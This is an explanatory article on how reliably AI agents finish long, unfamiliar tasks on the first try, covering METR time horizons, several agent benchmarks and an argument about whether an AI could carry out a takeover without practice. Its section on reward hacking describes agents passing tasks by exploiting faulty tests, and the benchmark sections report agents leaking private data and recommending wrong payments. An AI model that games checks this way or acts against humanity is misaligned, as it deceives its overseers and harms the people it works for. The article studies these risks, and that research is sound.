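# How reliably AI agents complete unfamiliar long tasks on the first attempt

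## What is first-attempt reliability, and why does it matter for AI risk?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Its first-attempt reliability is how often it completes a task in a single run, with no restart. Agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they fail many tasks when they get only one try.

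When an agent fails a task, most users lose some time and money and run it again. But some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI could seize control from humanity, and an AI that tried and failed would be unlikely to get a second attempt. People disagree about whether an AI could complete such a long and unfamiliar task without practice. There is little hard evidence on this question, and some of it comes from measuring how reliable current agents are.

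### One task, from instruction to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software agent Codex handles a small job, adding an architecture diagram to a software project's README, or introductory page. The model in Codex takes in and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

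The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model's first response contains some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a request to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Further tool calls would write the diagram into the file and check how it looks. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, the message reports a new diagram of the client/server architecture.

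A step is one pass through this loop, made up of the model's output, the action and its result. A run is the whole series of steps from the instruction to the closing message. Runs can be long, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. Each step works on the files and text left by earlier steps, so mistakes can propagate and compound, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, warns. The guide also notes that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. A success rate therefore applies to that combination of model and harness.

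Whether a run succeeded depends on its outcome, not on the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reports booking a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Test designers build this check into the task. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks: a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, automatic tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. The README job in Bolin's example has no such tests. The user replies that the diagram is not bad but lacks something, and nobody wrote down a standard for deciding whether that makes the first attempt a failure. Most of the published rates come from tasks with a written standard, which is one way those tasks differ from much real work.

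### Three success rates

A model's outputs are partly random, and the environment can vary too, so the same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each task as having a fixed but unknown chance of success for a given agent, and each run as a draw with that chance. Three different rates follow from this chance.

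If an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, its first-attempt success rate, which researchers usually write pass@1, is 60%. Over three independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 93.6% (1 − 0.4³, where 0.4³ is the chance that all three fail). The chance that all three succeed, the all-attempts success rate, is 0.6³, or 21.6%. In general, for a success chance p and k independent runs, the three rates are p, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ.

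| Rate | Usual notation | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| Success in at least one of k attempts | pass@k | 93.6% | 99.99% |
| Success in all k attempts | pass^k | 21.6% | 0.6% |

Every cell of the table describes the same agent. Someone who wants to show that it can do the task will quote the middle row, and someone who wants to show that it is unreliable will quote the bottom one. Anthropic recommends the middle rate for tools where one success is enough and the bottom rate for products whose users expect the same good result every time. The middle rate applies only if someone can recognise the good run among the bad ones and each bad run leaves the next one a clean start. A plan that can be tried only once meets neither condition, so its chance of success is the 60% rate for a single attempt.

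Testers can measure first-attempt success by running a task several times, as long as each run starts from the same point and the agent keeps no memory of earlier runs. Many published scores rest on a single run of each task, but more careful testers average several. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflow tasks, with 20 runs of each. An agent that succeeds in 12 of 20 runs has an estimated first-attempt rate of 60% on that task, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The average over the whole set is much more precise. If all 507 tasks had a true rate of 60%, the standard error of the average would be about half a percentage point.

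The same benchmark average can come from very different success rates on individual tasks. A score of 60% could mean that the agent has a 60% chance at every task, or that it always succeeds at three-fifths of them and never at the rest. If it attempted each task three times, it would on average succeed all three times on 21.6% of tasks in the first case and 60% in the second. In a less extreme example from Milletarì and Kundu, three-quarters of the tasks have a success rate of 20% and one quarter have a rate of 80%. The average is 35%, though no task has that rate. Cubing the average gives a 4.3% chance of passing all three runs, but cubing each group's rate and then taking the weighted average gives the correct figure of 13.4%. A benchmark average therefore can't simply be used as the odds of success for a single-attempt plan, which depends on one particular task.

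### Repairs, restarts and unfamiliar tasks

Suppose the agent in Bolin's example writes the diagram with a formatting error, sees that the page does not display properly and fixes it. The run still counts as a first-attempt success. This is in-run recovery, in which the agent notices and repairs its own mistake within the same attempt. It is possible because the loop returns the output of each command to the model, which can then try something else.

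First-attempt success excludes only restarts, in which somebody puts the folder back as it was, wipes the record of what the agent did and gives the instruction again. First-attempt rates therefore already include an agent's skill at recovering from mistakes, at least for mistakes it can see and fix in the test environment. An agent can repair a mistake with the time and means it still has, but a restart requires someone to undo everything that has happened since the beginning. This is easy in a disposable test environment and mostly impossible outside one. For example, an agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, but the recipient has still read the first message.

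The other distinction is between held-out tasks and unfamiliar ones. Developers commonly test an agent on held-out tasks, which they didn't use to build or tune it. In a typical case, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, balancing difficulty between the two groups. Research agents could work only with the 36 development tasks. The split guards against solutions that fit only those tasks. But both groups came from the same pool, with the same format and the same kind of automatic tests, and balancing the difficulty made them even more alike. The split also doesn't show what the underlying model, GPT-5.5, had seen in training.

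For AI risk, an unfamiliar task is one that neither appeared in training nor closely resembles a task that did. The boundary is not sharp, because every task resembles some earlier one in some respect, and outsiders rarely know what a model's training contained. A good score on held-out tasks is evidence about more tasks of the same kind, but how far it extends to other kinds has to be established separately.

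Milletarì and Kundu show why extra testing does not close this gap. Suppose that researchers draw M tasks at random from some larger population and run each one N times. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of the agent's success across that population, is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

where ρ is a task's true success rate, τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task, and E stands for the average over tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term. With the 20%-and-80% mix above and 100 tasks, one run per task gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Twenty runs bring it down to 2.7, and endless runs only to 2.6, because the remaining doubt is about the tasks that nobody tested. Even this presumes a random draw from the right population. If the tasks that matter are of another kind, no number of runs will correct the mix. A takeover is not in the population that any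 of these benchmarks samples, so every inference from their scores to a takeover is an extrapolation.

### The no-practice objection

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. A reader raised an objection in a question on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk.

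The questioner first notes that current AI systems become good at things by applying a great deal of computing power to a great deal of data. A language model learns from an enormous body of human writing. A chess program has less human material, but it can generate its own by playing against itself, because a program can easily check for checkmate. The questioner argues that neither route is open for real-world strategy, meaning plans that must deal with the whole range of possible actions, events and counter-moves. No large body of such strategies exists to train on, and developers can't produce one. Real experiments would be far too slow and expensive, where they were possible at all. A simulation would need a model of the world good enough to predict how any proposed action turns out, which presupposes the ability in dispute. The questioner concludes that AI of the current type will probably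 never devise strategies that would work against humanity.

In the discussion underneath, the questioner estimated that a language model's training includes something like a quadrillion small tests of its predictions. A real-world experiment, they said, is more like running a company on a given business plan for three months to see how much money it makes, which yields one data point. The questioner would change their mind if there were evidence that AI systems reach the same accuracy from less and less data, with no sign of levelling off.

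The objection depends heavily on the assumption that competence at large plans must come from very many examples of them. Other forum users disagreed, replying that models already draw on everything people have written about plans that worked and plans that failed. The objection as first stated is mainly about thinking up a strategy, but it extends naturally to carrying one out, since an AI that has never rehearsed a plan will discover its flaws only during the attempt that counts.

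Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the loss of the Mars Observer as an example of a project that had to work on the first attempt. The NASA probe cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which gathered in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics very well. Yudkowsky grants that all of this helped, and thinks the mission would have failed sooner without it. But no test on the ground had reproduced the eleven months of weightlessness, so the mission was the probe's first full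 trial.

He then responds to the objection that such a project consists of many small parts, some of which engineers can get wrong without disaster. He says it is a fallacy of composition to infer that the whole project is retriable because its parts are. The Mars Observer no doubt had faults that its controllers found and fixed in flight, but the mission was still one-shot because a large enough failure ended it and nobody could run it again. In the same way, a plan can allow only one attempt even if the agent carrying it out recovers from mistakes throughout.

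A comment on the *Irretrievability* essay separates two ideas combined in the phrase "first critical try". A try is critical if failure is unacceptable. It is a first try to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything before it.

Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to the humans who must align a superintelligent AI, or make sure its goals are safe. They can experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then get alignment right on one that could. Several commenters accepted that description but disputed how much the earlier experiments would teach. The no-practice objection applies the same reasoning to the AI. Its training and everyday work would resemble a takeover roughly as much as the vacuum chamber resembled the flight to Mars, and if practice on other things is not enough for human engineers, it may not be enough for the AI either.

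The value of practice on other tasks is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it, along with the length of task that agents can complete (their "time horizon"). These measurements need to establish how often an agent finishes a long task unlike anything it was trained on, when it can fix mistakes along the way but cannot start over.

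## How long a task can an agent finish on the first attempt?

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task they can finish. It measures a task's length by human task time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the human task time at which METR predicts that an agent using the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The longest 50% horizon of any public model rose from about one hour in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, to 27 hours in November 2026. The horizons METR has published for an 80% success rate are several times shorter.

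A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. A task that takes a person 12 hours could therefore take an agent an afternoon.

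### Timing people and running agents

METR draws its main set of tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, which consist mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and from a group of shorter software tasks. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. It must also be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

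METR first times professionals it hires from the three fields, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and mostly attended highly ranked universities. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and it asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

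METR first connects the model to a harness and tries the agent on a small development set of tasks, choosing among several harnesses and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. In each run the agent can take many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. METR repeats a run when its own equipment breaks or the task turns out to be faulty, but not when the agent simply fails. The share of runs that succeed is therefore an estimate of the first-attempt success rate.

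METR then checks the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task without doing what the task was meant to require. It uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers examine these and change scores where necessary. The reviewers also check that the agent had a large enough token budget. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

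Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones, with human task time on a logarithmic scale. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Each doubling of the human task time multiplies the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, by 2ᵇ.

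METR reads off the 80% horizon from the same curve. Solving the formula for any success rate q gives

h_q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/b)

For 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if b is 0.6, it is about a tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a b of about 0.595. On that curve, the model has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one. Other curves could describe the same fall in success, and they would differ most for very short and very long tasks.

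An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it originally put at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt would therefore not have changed the result on many of these tasks.

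Success in all six runs of a task is fairly weak evidence that an agent will complete it every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six 53% of the time (0.9⁶). METR's data can show which tasks an agent usually completes, but they can't distinguish a 90% chance of success from a 99% chance on any one task.

### From one hour to sixteen

In January 2026, METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows of this table use the new estimates, and the dates show when METR first published a result for each model. All the models come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

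| Model | First result | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
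| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours | At the limit of what the tasks could measure |

METR calculates the intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide, especially for the more capable models lower in the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The true value could be about the same as the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, or more than ten times higher.

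The 12-hour figure also reflects METR's correction, on 3 March 2026, of a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add when fitting a curve to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. Such an error changes the published horizons even though the agents did nothing differently.

Estimates of long horizons are uncertain mainly because METR had few long tasks. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. The set also had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and METR needs a good number of failures to find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a handful of results can change the estimate a lot.

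When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the excitement the result caused online and repeated METR's caution about noise. The model could clearly finish some tasks that would take a skilled person about two working days, but METR could not tell from its tasks whether the model's true horizon was 16 hours or 40.

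The January revision also shows how much an unchanged model's horizon can depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs. It had also switched testing software, and it compared the old and new software on the original tasks. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but a measured horizon reflects both the model and the software used to test it.

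Estimates of the growth rate are somewhat steadier. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the enlarged task set gave the same figure. But for models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower on it and newer ones higher. METR suspects the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

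### The November 2026 update

METR needed harder tasks to measure models beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of tasks with checkable answers. Public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, or more than three eight-hour working days. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

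A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. The overall rise fits the faster rate reasonably well. The horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months after March 2025, which is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, projected that agents would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. At the newer rate, they would get there much earlier. A 27-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would pass a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the tasks METR has used and applies only to the 50% success rate.

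The update also covered tasks that are harder to score. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. They were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but were still weak at some of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

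A likely reason is that developers have made much of the recent progress through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned what benchmarks show, told the magazine that the weaker results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. He welcomed the new evaluations and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

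The 27-hour figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers. A long real-world plan would probably also include decisions whose quality nobody can check at the time, and METR has no time horizon for that mixture.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

For someone who has only one attempt, the 80% horizon is more informative than the 50% horizon that most headlines give, although a one-in-five chance of failure is still high. The next table shows both. The first three models' figures come from METR's original task set, so their 50% horizons differ from those in the earlier table.

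| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | About 4 hours | 4 |

*tdko's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2025) collected the numbers for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. A user replied there that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against a prominent forecast that growth would keep speeding up, which had predicted 80% horizons of four hours by the end of 2025. Later results seemed at first to support this, because Claude Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon but an 80% horizon only two minutes longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded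 that the model's advantage was mainly on longer tasks.

The 80% horizon then rose quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the level the forecast had expected a few months earlier. Some of the increase since Claude Opus 4.5 may come from METR's change of tasks. Even so, the pattern in which agents handled longer tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones held for only a few models in late 2025 and early 2026.

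A large ratio means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Such an agent completes some very long tasks but still fails a fair number of short ones. Its abilities may be uneven, so that a 30-minute task in a weak area is harder for it than a ten-hour task in a strong one. Some of the short tasks may also be faulty, or have human completion times that are badly wrong. Either problem would flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80% horizon.

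If the ratio for the best models in November 2026 fell within the table's range, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of between two and a half and seven hours. This rough calculation is based on older models and could easily be wrong for newer ones.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

A plan that must work the first time needs a success rate much higher than 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR says an accurate estimate would require many more very short tasks, which are difficult to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on small choices in the method and on any broken tasks. If errors in the tests made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 99%.

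Limited testing is also a problem. A tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at a given kind of task. METR has about 1,000 runs per agent, but they are spread over tasks that range from very short to more than eight hours.

The formula's estimates of 99% horizons are not believable. The fitted curves give 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and almost ten minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was only a third longer. This thirtyfold difference comes almost entirely from the steepness of the two curves, which METR estimated from tasks with much lower success rates. Nobody has shown that the logistic curve still fits at 99%.

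METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have followed similar trends. If METR is right, the 99% horizon is also doubling every few months. But its current length is unknown, and that length determines whether an agent could be trusted with a single attempt today.

### When a passing run is a cheat

A horizon also depends on whether METR counts runs that pass by reward hacking as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out. This choice can change the horizon more than one would expect.

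Suppose that an agent has the same curve as Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours when cheating counts as failure. On 12-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 50% of runs, cheats in 10% and fails without cheating in 40%. If testers count the cheating runs as successes, its success rate on these tasks rises to 60%, and its 50% horizon rises to almost 24 hours if the curve is equally steep. If they exclude those runs, the success rate is 50 out of 90, or 56%, and the horizon is about 17.5 hours. The way testers count cheating can therefore almost double the reported horizon. The effect is this large because the curve is shallow, so a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way.

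Counting cheating runs as failures makes sense for a measure of first-attempt reliability, because the agent didn't do the task. It only passed a faulty test, and real work may have no such test. However, this method may understate what the agent can do, because some of those runs might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been there. In that case, the true horizon lies between the low figure and the high one.

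The result also depends on how many cheats the reviewers find, because a run that nobody flags keeps its passing score. METR reduces the problem by repairing or removing tasks that are easy to cheat on, which was one reason for its changes in January 2026. But as agents get better at finding loopholes, the measurement depends more on the reviewers' ability to catch cheating.

### Criticism of the measure

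METR's chart of horizons over time has become one of the most widely shared pieces of evidence that AI is improving quickly, and it has also drawn much criticism. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin notes that people often use the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and carry little penalty for mistakes, and that the human testers were few and unrepresentative.

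METR accepts much of the point about realism. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the measure, responded to common misinterpretations in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, published in METR's *Notes*. On its results page, METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

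OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed at only 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore does not carry over to research in general.

The growth rate is better supported than the horizons themselves. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly between fields. It also repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, and found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, reports that one of the method's authors believes the central findings survive the criticism he has replied to. The central finding is the trend, and Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks weakens it less than it weakens claims about what an agent can do at a given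 moment.

Part of the complaint about human testers is that there were too few of them. In January 2026, METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and the times for many other tasks came from only a few people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

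Some of the bias may make the models' horizons look too short. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and those who failed or gave up would often have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the estimated task lengths increased, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating recent growth.

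The testers were also outsiders to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer on the first day. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because professionals usually know their projects well. Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. This is a serious objection for an employer who wants to replace an experienced engineer, since a 27-hour task might take that engineer only three hours. It matters less for unfamiliar tasks, because nobody has done the work before, so a newcomer's time is a reasonable measure of difficulty.

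Witkin's objection about mistakes is the most relevant to single-attempt plans. In METR's tasks, an agent works in a contained environment and is scored on the final result, so it loses no points for mistakes it fixes along the way. Most mistakes there are easy to undo. If some of the same mistakes alerted an opponent or destroyed something the agent needed, runs that METR counts as successes would fail, but METR's time horizons don't measure how many.

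## How often do agents finish unseen software, web and office tasks?

On most of the main tests in use in late 2026, the best agents complete about 40% to 70% of tasks in a single run. These tests cover everyday errands, freelance projects, office work and software. On a few demanding tests of professional work, the best result is still between 10% and 20%. Many of these tests include more of the problems found in ordinary work, such as outdated files and conflicting records, than METR's tasks do. One of them also fails an agent for harmful mistakes.

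### Everyday requests

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks of the kind people give to a personal assistant, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. They started with more than 10 million requests from users who had agreed to share them for research, and grouped similar requests. A language model described a typical scenario for each of 233 groups, and developers built tasks from these scenarios. Each task has a request, typically about 43 words long, and a simulated collection of emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. The median task has 188 files, many of them irrelevant and some out of date. Two senior reviewers had to approve every task.

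One task asks the agent to pick a restaurant where four friends can eat after work. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but a newer email says it is closed for a private party. The available table at a second restaurant is at a more distant branch. One friend can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and the user has to be back online by 8:45 pm. Only one restaurant meets all the conditions. The user also wants a short note naming the files the agent relied on for budget and timing.

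Ninety of the tasks have a list of yes-or-no criteria, usually seven or eight, and a language model opens the agent's files and checks each criterion. The other ten have automatic tests. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. On the restaurant task, agents chose the right place in 522 of 531 runs but met all nine criteria in only 152. Another 331 runs failed only because the note did not name all the required files.

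Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts. They ran every task three times at each setting. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, so the total was 53,100 runs.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest first-attempt success rate, at 62.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. The rate for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna was 18.8%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three runs on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. It failed all three runs on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on about another quarter, where success on a single attempt would have depended on luck. Across all the models and harnesses, the success rates were 44.4% on the first attempt, 61.2% for at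 least one success in three runs and 28.2% for success in all three.

The choice of harness made little difference on average, with scores between 42.9% and 45.2%, but it mattered more for some models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65.3% of runs in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. More reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 60.1% to 64.3%. The best combination of model, harness and effort reached only 67.3%.

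Some individual results are probably wrong, because the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, makes mistakes. It was also one of the models under test. Human annotators checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria and agreed with 250 out of 278. They would have passed 16 of the 80 criteria that it failed, and failed 12 of the 198 that it passed. Koc and colleagues also had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

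The tasks were new, and Koc and colleagues plan to publish only 20 of them, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. But Parsewave, which employs many of the researchers, has used the same method to make training tasks for leading AI labs, so the models may have trained on similar tasks.

### Harmful mistakes

More than half of ShellBench's criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email. Agents failed at least one of these criteria in 15.7% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 9.4%. Many of these runs had other faults too, but 9.9% of the 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correctness still failed on safety.

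In one task, the agent has to reconcile a set of freight charges. It recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 runs (40%). A careful user might notice the error before paying, but an agent authorized to make payments could already have sent the money.

The safety figures also count some omissions as failures. Among the 20 tasks chosen for release, the most commonly failed safety criterion requires a plan to make sure that somebody collects a child from school. An answer that never mentions the child fails, and agents failed this criterion in 79.5% of runs. Koc and colleagues found that omission alone was enough to fail six of the ten most commonly failed safety criteria in those tasks. They did not measure how much harm each failure would cause. The judge mainly examines the files an agent leaves behind, so it could miss a harmful action that left no trace in them.

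### Freelance and professional projects

In October 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields from game development to data analysis. An agent succeeds if its work would be acceptable as a commissioned job. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reported that the best of the first six agents, from the startup Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, and no agent did more than $1,810 worth of acceptable work.

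Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also ran in better harnesses, so the models themselves account for only part of that rise. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for that model, more than 16 times the best rate 13 months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra reached 20.8%.

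The published rates are all multiples of 1/240, allowing for rounding. This suggests the graders judged one result for each of 240 projects, which would make the figures first-attempt success rates.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, is a larger test built from work that professionals had already done. More than 250 experts contributed to its 1,490 tasks by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks come from 55 fields, including finance, engineering, medicine and visual effects. For example, an agent may have to turn a circuit diagram into a finished board layout. It works on a virtual computer with the professional software installed, and each run can last up to five hours.

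Scripts then compare most of the results with an expert's reference version. Many tasks also have a basic condition that the work must meet to earn any credit. If an agent's instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, the work scores zero, however accurate the rest is.

In mid-2026, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest, and no other agent passed more than one of those 38. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, one of the main researchers, said the team built the test to check predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

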